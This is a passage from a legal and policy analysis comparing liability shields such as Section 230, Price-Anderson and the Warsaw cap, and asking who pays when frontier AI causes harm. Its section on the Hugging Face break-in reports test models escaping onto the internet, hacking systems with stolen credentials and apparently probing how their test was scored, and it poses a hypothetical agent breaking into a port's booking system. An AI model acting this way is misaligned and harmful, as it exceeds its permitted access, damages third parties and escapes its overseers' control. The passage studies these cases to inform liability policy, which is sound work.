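Insurers adapt to a shield too. American home insurance doesn't cover nuclear accidents, leaving them to Price-Anderson. Puffert describes a similar problem with railways, which keep an old track gauge because new wheels must fit the old track and new track must fit the old wheels. *Path Dependence and Legal Development* makes the general point that how far a rule can be changed depends on how many other parts of the law rely on it. But most insurance policies run for only a year, so insurers willing to sell the missing cover could adapt fairly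 quickly.

### A version of Section 230 in trade agreements

A legislature can also make a shield harder to change by promising other countries to keep it. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020, includes a clause modelled on Section 230. Article 19.17, in the Government of Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, bars members from treating an online service as the creator of material when determining liability for harm, except to the extent that the service helped create it. The law professor Eric Goldman welcomed the clause in *Good News! USMCA (a/k/a NAFTA 2.0) Embraces Section 230-Like Internet Immunity* (2018), and believed that no earlier trade agreement or treaty had contained anything like it.

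Canada had no equivalent law, according to *Expansion of Section 230 of U.S. Communications Decency Act* (Retail Consumer Products Law, 2020), which also reports that an American trade advisory committee wanted the chapter to serve as a model for later agreements. The industry group NetChoice said in *USMCA Interactive Computer Service Provisions Put America’s Digital Economy First* that Canada and Mexico would benefit from copying the American rule. A digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan has a similar clause. In *Exporting the First Amendment Through Trade*, Liu (2022) argued against making the rule a global norm, because it complicates the balance between free speech and other interests.

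The clause could become an obstacle to repealing Section 230, because the United States might be in breach if its courts then held hosts liable as though they had written their users' posts. But the article is more general than American law, as DisCo, a technology industry blog, notes. It might be compatible with the rule Kenneth Zeran wanted, since a host that ignores a complaint would arguably be liable for its own inaction and not as the author. *Did Canada Get Section 230 Shoved Down Its Throat* (Stephens 2019) explains that the clause does not cover intellectual property or prevent the enforcement of criminal law. Under an annex, FOSTA also counts as a measure to protect public morals, and Congress might defend new rules on child safety in the same way.

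Only Canada or Mexico could bring a complaint, and they have little reason to protect American platforms from American lawsuits. For now, the clause probably restricts those two countries more than it restricts Congress.

### The four laws compared

| | Section 230 | DMCA, Section 512 | EU e-commerce directive | Price-Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 1996 | 1998 | 2000 | 1957 |
| Type of shield | Immunity | Safe harbour | Safe harbour | Cap, indemnity and channelling |
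| Main conditions | None for material left up; good faith for removals under (c)(2) | Hosts remove material on notice; all services have a policy on repeat infringers | Hosts do not know of illegal material, or remove it quickly | Owners buy insurance; owners of large reactors also owe retrospective premiums |
| Sunset clause | None | None | None, but regular reviews | For new reactors only |
| Main amendments | 1998, 2018 | 2010 (minor) | Copyright exception in 2019; re-enacted in 2022 | 1965, 1966, 1975, 1988, 2005, 2024 |
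| State in December 2026 | In force; repeal bills pending | In force; *Cox* reduced the liability behind it | In force within the Digital Services Act | In force; new reactors eligible until the end of 2065 |
| Best-supported reason for lasting | Precedent, and opponents who disagree | Organised industries on both sides, and private deals | Broad satisfaction | Low visible cost, and other arrangements that rely on it |

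Section 230 shows the clearest signs of legal lock-in. Courts widened its protection and dismissed cases without developing a rule that could replace it, and its critics can't agree on one. But some senators think repeal would be a mistake, so political support also explains part of its survival.

Scattered victims explain the DMCA's survival much less well. Music and film companies lobby at least as effectively as platforms do, and neither side has been able to rewrite the statute since 1998. YouTube's Content ID also gave the largest copyright owners much of what they might otherwise have demanded from Congress. Users whose lawful posts disappear are the scattered group here, and they have gained the least from private deals.

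EU lawmakers considered alternatives in 2020 and mostly preferred the existing rules. Precedent mattered less there because the Court of Justice first narrowed the exemption for hosts and later widened it again.

Price-Anderson has the strongest ties to other arrangements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the nuclear compensation treaty, in force since 2015, requires each member to run a domestic system like Price-Anderson. That requirement is an obstacle to simple repeal, which the USMCA clause may not be, but the treaty does not stop Congress from raising the liability cap.

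Taken alone, these four laws make early shields look more durable than they are, because a shield that failed quickly would not have become a standard example. Including protections for shipowners, airlines and rocket companies helps correct this bias, though these are not a random sample either.

### Shipowners since 1851

Congress passed the Limitation of Liability Act in 1851 to encourage investment in shipping. If an accident happens without the owner's "privity or knowledge", the owner can limit what it owes for property damage to the ship's value after the voyage plus its earnings from that voyage. If a collision reduced a ship's value from $80 million to $40 million, the cap would be about $40 million. If the ship sank, the cap would be close to zero, so victims of the worst wrecks can receive the least. For deaths and injuries, the law provides a minimum fund of $420 per ton of the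 ship's tonnage.

The original reasons for the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 have weakened. The Congressional Research Service's *The Baltimore Bridge Collapse and the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851* (2024) quotes a court that called the Act a product of the time before corporations and modern insurance became common. Today an investor in a shipping company can usually lose only the investment, with or without the Act.

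The House voted in 2010 to repeal the cap, but the bill never got past a Senate committee. *Key Bridge Collapse Shipowner Could Legally Skirt Liability* (2024), an article in the left-wing magazine *Jacobin*, blames lobbying by oil and shipping companies. Defenders of the Act reply that most shipping nations have some kind of limit, and that insurers set their premiums assuming owners can use the limit. Congress did remove the cap for some small passenger vessels after a fire aboard the *Conception* killed 34 people in 2019. That suggests legislators can act when an accident draws attention to the victims, at least if the businesses affected are small.

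Courts have also limited the Act by asking what the owner's managers knew. When a cargo ship brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida and killed 35 people, an appeals court refused to apply the cap because the owner had failed to train the crew properly and had an unwritten policy of disobeying some maritime regulations. In another case, a court let the owner limit its liability after a fishing vessel struck an oil platform, because the captain had a spotless record and the errors were navigational.

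The container ship *Dali* destroyed Baltimore's Key Bridge in March 2024, killing six workers, and its owner asked a court to cap its liability at about $43 million under the Limitation of Liability Act. Squire Patton Boggs' *Increased Liability for Foreign Vessel Owners* describes a bill introduced in response that could have radically changed how the Act applies. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

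Many of those who lost money would have recovered nothing even without the 1851 Act. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, reports that the parties had settled or dropped most of the 54 civil claims by August 2026. Judge James Bredar then dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic loss, including those of longshoremen and of sugar and energy companies. He relied on a 1927 Supreme Court decision that bars people from recovering such losses unless the accident damaged their own property. Repealing a shield therefore does less than its opponents may expect when ordinary law also limits what people can recover.

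### How airlines lost their cap

The cap on airline liability is the clearest example of an early shield that ended. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 limited damages for a passenger's death or injury on an international flight to 125,000 gold francs, worth about $8,300 by the 1960s. In return, passengers did not have to prove negligence. The airline was liable unless it proved it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the harm. The cap did not apply if the airline committed wilful misconduct.

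A 1955 protocol doubled the cap, but American officials still thought it too low, and the United States did not ratify the protocol. In November 1965 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the convention. Just before the notice ran out, airlines serving the country agreed to pay up to $75,000 per passenger on those routes and to give up the defence that they had taken proper care. The United States then withdrew its notice.

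For the next thirty years, governments failed to bring a better limit into force. A 1971 protocol never took effect. In 1983 the US Senate rejected a later protocol, which would have raised the cap but applied it even to wilful misconduct. Inflation reduced the real value of $75,000 by almost 80% between 1966 and 1995. The low cap gave families a strong reason to spend years trying to prove wilful misconduct. Juries found it in the cases of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983, and Pan Am Flight 103, which a bomb destroyed over Lockerbie in 1988.

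The airlines themselves finally gave up the cap. Japanese carriers waived it in 1992, and in 1995 the International Air Transport Association, the industry's trade body, drew up an agreement for others to do the same. The EU made unlimited liability compulsory for its own airlines in 1997. The Montreal Convention of 1999, in force since 2003, put the change into a new treaty. It made airlines strictly liable for proven damages up to a threshold, then about $135,000 per passenger. Damages above the threshold are uncapped, but an airline can avoid paying them by proving it was not at fault.

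The Warsaw cap on airline liability was easier to end than Section 230 for several reasons. The United States could threaten to leave without any other country's vote, and airlines could waive the cap by contract. Crash victims were easy to identify, and their claims were large enough to attract lawyers. American airlines also flew domestic routes without the cap, so they knew they could insure against larger claims. Even so, 34 years passed between the American notice of withdrawal and the new treaty.

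### Rocket launches

Congress created a financial shield for commercial rocket launches in 1988. A launch company must insure against the largest loss that regulators consider reasonably likely, up to $500 million for claims by the public. If the damage is greater, the government may pay up to another $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989, but only if Congress votes to provide the money. The company is responsible for anything beyond that. The law indemnifies launch companies but doesn't cap their liability, so it protects them less completely than Price-Anderson protects nuclear companies.

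The original promise was for five years. Congress has extended it repeatedly, once for only a year, and the extension it passed in 2015 ran until September 2025. Supporters argue that foreign governments protect their own launch companies, much as defenders of the 1851 Act point to other shipping nations. The renewals kept the basic division of costs. No accident had required the government to pay by 2015, which made the promise easier to renew.

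### Do sunset clauses work?

A sunset clause is supposed to make inaction favor a shield's opponents, since supporters must win a vote to keep the shield. Legislators can let the shield expire, renew it on new terms or renew it routinely.

| Deadline | What Congress did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson, 1967 | Renewed it in 1965 and let the federal share shrink | New terms |
| Price-Anderson, 1977 | Renewed it in 1975 and introduced retrospective premiums | New terms |
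| Price-Anderson, 1987 | Renewed it a year late and raised the cap about tenfold | Temporary expiry, then new terms |
| Price-Anderson, 2002 | Let authority for new plants lapse twice, then raised premiums in 2005 | Temporary expiry, then new terms |
| Price-Anderson, 2025 | Renewed it in 2024 with the same terms for American power plants | Routine renewal |
| Space launch, several dates | Extended it with the same basic division of costs | Routine renewal |

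No shield in this group ended because its sunset date passed. But the deadlines led to better terms for victims and taxpayers, at least until 2005, and made Congress consider questions it could otherwise have ignored. Brown records that legislators debated whether the Energy Department's contractors should keep their indemnity after gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In 1988 Congress let them keep it but strengthened the civil and criminal penalties for safety violations. An attempt to hold contractors more accountable failed in 2005.

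The effect faded when renewal became a small item in a larger bill. Congress put short extensions of Price-Anderson into defence and spending laws in the early 2000s, and put the forty-year extension of 2024 into a spending law too. Any member who wanted different terms would have had to hold up the whole bill.

A deadline also puts little pressure on companies that keep their protection after it passes. Existing reactors stayed covered during every lapse, so their owners could wait. The American notice to leave the Warsaw Convention put more pressure on airlines, because it would have removed the treaty's protection from those already flying. Within six months they accepted a liability cap nine times as high.

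### Do some shields last because they work?

Pierson warns against assuming that an institution survives because it serves a useful purpose, since it may have outlived whatever gave it an early advantage. It is just as risky to assume that it survives only because it came first. The economist Paul David's best-known example of lock-in was the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly kept the faster Dvorak design from replacing it. But Liebowitz and Margolis found that the evidence for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and they cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Anyone who calls a liability shield locked in should show that a better rule was available and would have been worth the effort of changing.

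The EU exemptions fit the favourable explanation best, because lawmakers compared them with other rules and chose to re-enact them. Price-Anderson fits partly, since it assures victims of some payment, but no large accident has tested the scheme. The evidence on Section 230 is mixed, since many legislators who dislike the immunity still think the internet would be worse without any protection.

The United States would probably limit shipowners' liability even if Congress were replacing the 1851 Act today, since many countries have joined a 1976 convention that also caps it. But the amount would be different. Squire Patton Boggs estimates that under the convention's formula, as since amended, the *Dali*'s owner might have owed up to about $57 million for property damage and $114 million for deaths and injuries, together about four times the cap it requested.

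Inertia seems to have preserved the amounts in these laws more than the shields themselves. Other countries still cap shipowners' liability but have dropped formulas like the American one. Congress has kept a $560 million limit for small reactors since 1957, and international airlines relied on the $75,000 limit for decades after inflation had made it inadequate. Outdated amounts are easier to fix than the other problems. Congress tied the retrospective premium for large reactors to inflation in 1988, and the Montreal Convention requires a review of its limits every five years.

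## Who pays now when a frontier AI system causes harm?

Congress has not given AI developers a liability shield specific to AI. People harmed by a frontier model in the United States therefore rely on ordinary law, mostly the state tort law that the older shields displaced. Courts have decided few AI cases, and appeals courts have barely begun to address the main questions.

### What an injured person must prove

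A negligence claim against a developer depends on how careful a reasonable developer would have been and whether the developer owed that care to strangers. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle how careful companies must be or who owes damages when an AI agent goes wrong. Both questions are harder to answer because deployers, the people and businesses that use a system, also shape what a model does through their instructions.

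Suppose a freight company tells an AI agent to find an open loading slot, and the agent breaks into a port's booking system to get one. The port could sue the freight company for poor supervision or the agent's developer for poor safeguards, and each would blame the other. In many states a jury could divide the damages between them.

Product liability focuses on the product more than on the developer's conduct. The claimant usually has to show that the design was defective, often by pointing to a safer one, or that the warnings were inadequate. But courts have traditionally not treated information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit held that product liability did not apply to the book's contents. A chatbot is partly a machine whose design can be defective and partly a source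 of information like the encyclopedia.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000, but its main offences require intentional access. If an AI agent breaks into a system without instructions, no one has obviously intended the access. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not the software, does the "accessing" under this law. The technology blog Techdirt points out that the hard part is deciding which person. Since 2001 the Act has also barred suits under it for negligent software design, which is a small liability shield.

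Under these rules, the victim may have no claim against anyone if the developer took reasonable care and nobody intended the break-in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), warns that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human and "no one could be liable under current law".

Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it, so the law doesn't impose strict liability.

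### Does Section 230 cover a chatbot's answers?

Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for material it helped to create, and a chatbot composes its own sentences. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the section, have both said it does not cover generative AI, and most commentators agree. Matt Perault, who had argued that weakening the immunity could help the largest platforms, wrote in 2023 that Section 230 probably would not protect ChatGPT. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during the argument in *Gonzalez*, saying that AI that writes poetry or polemics does more than select other people's content.

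The lawyer Jess Miers has argued the opposite. A model learns from other people's writing and responds to a user's request, so in her view it resembles a search engine, which Section 230 protects when it displays extracts from websites. The argument is plausible when a chatbot accurately quotes a defamatory article, but much weaker when the chatbot invents the accusation. In that case no other author wrote the false claim, so under the test from *Roommates.com* the developer contributes what makes the text unlawful.

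Courts have not yet decided how to treat cases between these extremes, such as an AI summary that exaggerates what a news article alleged. A developer that wants protection faces a different problem when an agent takes actions. If an agent breaks into a company's server, the company is complaining about the intrusion, not about anything the agent published.

Even where Section 230 applies, it may now protect companies less. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from suit. A company that fails to get a case dismissed may therefore have to go to trial before it can appeal. Techdirt criticised the ruling, arguing that early dismissal was the law's main benefit.

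### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had close ties to it. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling resembles *Lemmon v. Snap*, since both courts separated how a company built its product from what people read on it.

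*Garcia* is an influential decision but a weak precedent. It came from a trial court before any fact-finding, and no other court has to follow it. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

OpenAI is now contesting the same points in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This is a negligence argument, and its strength will depend on what the gunman typed and what OpenAI's systems detected. The widow of one victim replies that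 free speech does not excuse the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Courts have ruled both for and against AI companies in defamation cases. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced an embezzlement claim. The journalist had not believed it, and the court found no negligence or damages. In July 2026 Google was ordered to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). Neither case established a general rule on liability for accusations invented by AI.

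Governments are also suing. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, in complaints that share large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026)). British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the gunman's violent activity on ChatGPT.

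### The Hugging Face break-in

All of these suits concern what a chatbot told somebody, but California's suit of November 16, 2026 is over actions that AI agents took while their developer was still testing them.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to City & State PA (2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told them to attack Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August that the models seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

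Hugging Face was the immediate victim, but not the only one. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes similar attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. It alleges that the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI had removed safeguards for the tests while assuring the public that it kept the tests under strict control. It missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

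OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major lab had identified (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). Anthropic has disclosed that its own models breached three companies during security tests.

Several kinds of claim could apply to the break-in, but California is using only the first two in this table.

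| Claim | Who could bring it | What the claimant must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition | The state | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | Deciding how many violations occurred |
| Public nuisance | The state | An unreasonable and substantial interference with a right the public shares | Much of the harm is a risk of future attacks |
| Negligence | Hugging Face | Careless testing caused its losses | The losses may be purely economic |
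| Federal hacking law | Hugging Face or federal prosecutors | A person intentionally gained unauthorised access | Nobody seems to have intended it |
| Product liability | People whom a defective product injures | The product was defective | OpenAI was testing the models, not selling them |

The unfair competition claim is probably the state's strongest. California has to prove only that OpenAI's practices broke the law, were unfair or were likely to mislead the public, not that anyone lost money. If OpenAI described its testing as secure while knowing that agents could escape, the state could win without the court having to decide any difficult question about AI.

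The main provision caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000. But courts can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, counting individual communications. OpenAI's potential penalty therefore depends more on how many people received its safety assurances than on how many computers its agents entered.

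Public nuisance is a broader and less certain claim. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes because they had promoted it while knowing the danger. Courts in other states have been less willing to extend nuisance law to products. California's claim against OpenAI rests partly on what the company's agents might do, whereas the lead paint was already in people's homes. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business and make it give up profits from its allegedly risky practices.

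Neither claim would necessarily compensate Hugging Face, which would have to sue for its own losses. If the state's account is accurate, a court would probably find it easy to blame OpenAI for careless testing. Pusateri's point about other labs would not be a complete defense, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable because its tugs lacked working radios, even though most tugs did not carry them.

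Proving carelessness might not be enough. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not sue for negligence to recover lost income when the leak had not injured anyone there or damaged their property. The same kind of rule defeated most economic claims after the Baltimore bridge collapse. Hugging Face could argue that intruders had damaged its systems or data, but it is unclear how courts would treat an intrusion that mainly led to investigation and security costs.

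A victim could also ask a court to treat tests of dangerous AI agents like the use of explosives, for which liability is strict. One factor in the court's decision would be whether reasonable care can eliminate the serious risk. California's argument that better safeguards would have contained the agents supports treating the case as negligence. OpenAI's argument that every major lab has the problem could support strict liability, because it suggests that reasonable care may not be enough.

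A public-interest law nonprofit has also sued OpenAI over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Until a judge rules in one of these cases, the main burden on OpenAI may be the investigation. California complains that the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

### The contest in Washington

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On October 9 a White House task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

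Judges can adapt existing law to technologies nobody anticipated, which is an advantage, as Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argued to a Senate subcommittee on September 30 (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)). But Ohm also said that hacking laws may fail because they require intent, and urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Bessent's position is persuasive only if victims can win in court, and they could not in the gap that Weil describes.

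| Proposal | Main provisions | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Treats AI systems as products and lets injured people sue developers in federal court | Introduced in September 2025 |
| House draft (Obernolte and Trahan) | Audits of leading developers; a three-year bar on state laws about AI development | Published in June 2026 |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | A duty of care, power to block unsafe models, and pre-emption of state AI laws | Under negotiation, with no published text by mid-September 2026 |
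| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developer liability for harm to third parties even after reasonable care | Published as a draft in October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act would settle the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product. Developers could owe damages for a defective design or inadequate warnings, and deployers could be liable if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. States could still give victims stronger protection.

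The Hawley-Murphy bill would change the hacking law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill covers both developers and operators of agents. Hawley had said it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness means ignoring a serious risk one knows about, which is harder to prove than negligence. Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as placing reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds closer to negligence. Under either description, the victim would still have to prove fault, but not that someone intended the particular attack.

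Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would remove that requirement to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Under such a rule, Hugging Face could base its case on what the agents did and what the damage cost, without proving that OpenAI's testing was careless. A careful developer would also pay for harm it could not have prevented. This is an obvious objection to the rule, but on Shavell's analysis the effect is partly intended, because it discourages firms from doing too much of a risky activity.

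The two comprehensive drafts combine new duties with limits on the states. Trahan wrote the June draft with Republican Jay Obernolte (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours.

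The Senate draft would apply only to the most capable models. Developers would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could go to court if the government blocked a release (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This duty of care would directly help victims only if they could sue developers for breaching it, as they can under negligence law. If only the government could enforce the duty, a hospital that lost its computers to a rogue AI agent would gain nothing directly.

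None of these proposals had become law by early December, and they will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will then control both chambers. Other bills would protect developers outright.

### How pre-emption can become a shield

A federal law can protect developers from damages without mentioning liability. A statute that displaces "state law" on AI development could also displace the tort rules under which victims sue.

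Suppose Congress bars states from regulating how companies develop AI models, and has a federal agency fine companies that test them carelessly. An agent then escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the developer for negligence. The developer replies that a jury verdict about careless testing is state regulation, because it would force developers to test differently. If the court agrees, the hospital loses its state claim and has no federal one. It would bear its own losses, even if the developer paid a fine.

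Whether a court would agree depends heavily on the statute's wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient whose heart catheter burst could not sue its maker under state law. Regulators had approved the device, and Congress had barred states from adding different "requirements", which the Court read to include tort duties. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court allowed a suit over a boat propeller because a bar on a state "law or regulation" did not extend to tort claims.

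Nuclear power provides the closest precedent. States cannot regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a jury could still award punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. The Court relied partly on Price-Anderson, which Congress passed on the assumption that state tort law would continue to apply. Congress can therefore set a single federal safety standard and still let victims sue under state law, but it should say so clearly.

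A clause preserving ordinary damages claims matters more when the government can block releases. If the government reviewed a model and allowed its release, the developer could argue, as Medtronic did, that a jury should not second-guess the government's decision. The clause would greatly weaken that argument, although courts sometimes find that a claim conflicts with federal law despite such a clause.

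A three-year limit would not remove the problem either. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a bar on state laws related to AI development. If such a bar covered tort claims, Congress would have to specify whether people could later sue over models companies built during those three years. Otherwise the protection might continue past the deadline, as it did for reactors that were already covered when Price-Anderson's authority lapsed.

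Pre-emption of that kind would also undermine the administration's own policy of relying on lawsuits to keep AI safe, because it would remove most of the state law behind those lawsuits without replacing it.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU has answered some of these questions by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older products. Like the e-commerce directive, the new directive works through national legislation.

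The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable, even if it was not careless, when a defect causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used only for work are excluded. A developer whose model forms part of another company's product can be liable alongside that company. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

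The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Suppose an AI health app tells a woman to take a dangerous dose of her medicine. If she can show that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence about the app. If the company refuses, the court presumes the app was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

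A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence may matter a great deal for frontier models, whose behaviour can surprise their developers. It should be weaker once companies have publicly reported a type of failure, as they now have with agents that escape from tests. Member states can also disallow the defence in some cases.

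The directive also abolished the option to cap liability. The 1985 law let each country cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, at no less than 70 million European currency units, the forerunner of the euro. Germany set its cap at €85 million. That cap would have protected the maker of a widely used AI model far more than the maker of a defective household appliance.

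The new rules would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim and OpenAI had not placed the experimental models on the market. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have covered claims by companies. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company attacked by an escaped agent must therefore rely on national law and, in most cases, prove fault and causation without those measures.

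## What shields are proposed for AI developers, and do the precedents fit?

Since 2025, American lawmakers and researchers have proposed several liability shields for AI developers, none of which has become law. Two bills would protect developers that publish safety documents. Two research proposals would require more of developers, either private inspection or compulsory insurance. Internet law is the closer precedent when a person misuses a model, and nuclear law is closer when an AI agent does damage that nobody asked it to do.

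### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) in February. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. It must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. A frontier model is one whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations or whose computing costs more than $100 million.

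To qualify, a developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report at release summarising its risk assessments. The bill does not clearly require the developer to keep following the protocol after release. A developer can skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated. A developer that already has a similar protocol can also qualify by accepting the EU's safety rules for general-purpose models or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

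The $1 billion threshold has the strange effect that victims can recover less when the damage is greater. If a careless developer's agent sabotages several factories and destroys $900 million of equipment, the owners can sue for negligence and may recover all of it. If the agent destroys $1.1 billion, they recover nothing from the developer unless they can prove recklessness. Price-Anderson, by contrast, covers smaller accidents in full and leaves losses uncompensated only when the damage exceeds the cap.

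The bill has no expiry date, but the shield would end once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. Those requirements would not have to mention damages, so a federal law that only made developers publish safety reports might restore ordinary liability in Illinois.

OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land (2026) reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer, of the company's Global Affairs team, testified that conflicting state rules could cause friction without improving safety, and that state laws can help if they lead towards a federal system. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not commonly require intent or recklessness, and that a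 company's state of mind typically doesn't matter at all.

The critics seem right that Illinois would have received too little in return. California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so the public would have learned nothing new from much of the paperwork. Access for federal testers is worth more, but the bill made it optional.

The bill stalled in the spring. The Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026), lists three extensions of a committee deadline and no vote before the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22. Cunningham had already told Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief. Legislators instead passed a bill that requires major developers to disclose risks, report safety incidents and undergo annual independent audits. AI companies backed that bill, according to Governing's *Illinois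 Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker said he intended to sign it.

### The RISE Act

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, *S. 2081*, in June 2025. The bill addresses everyday mistakes rather than catastrophes. It would protect a developer when its product makes an error while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client.

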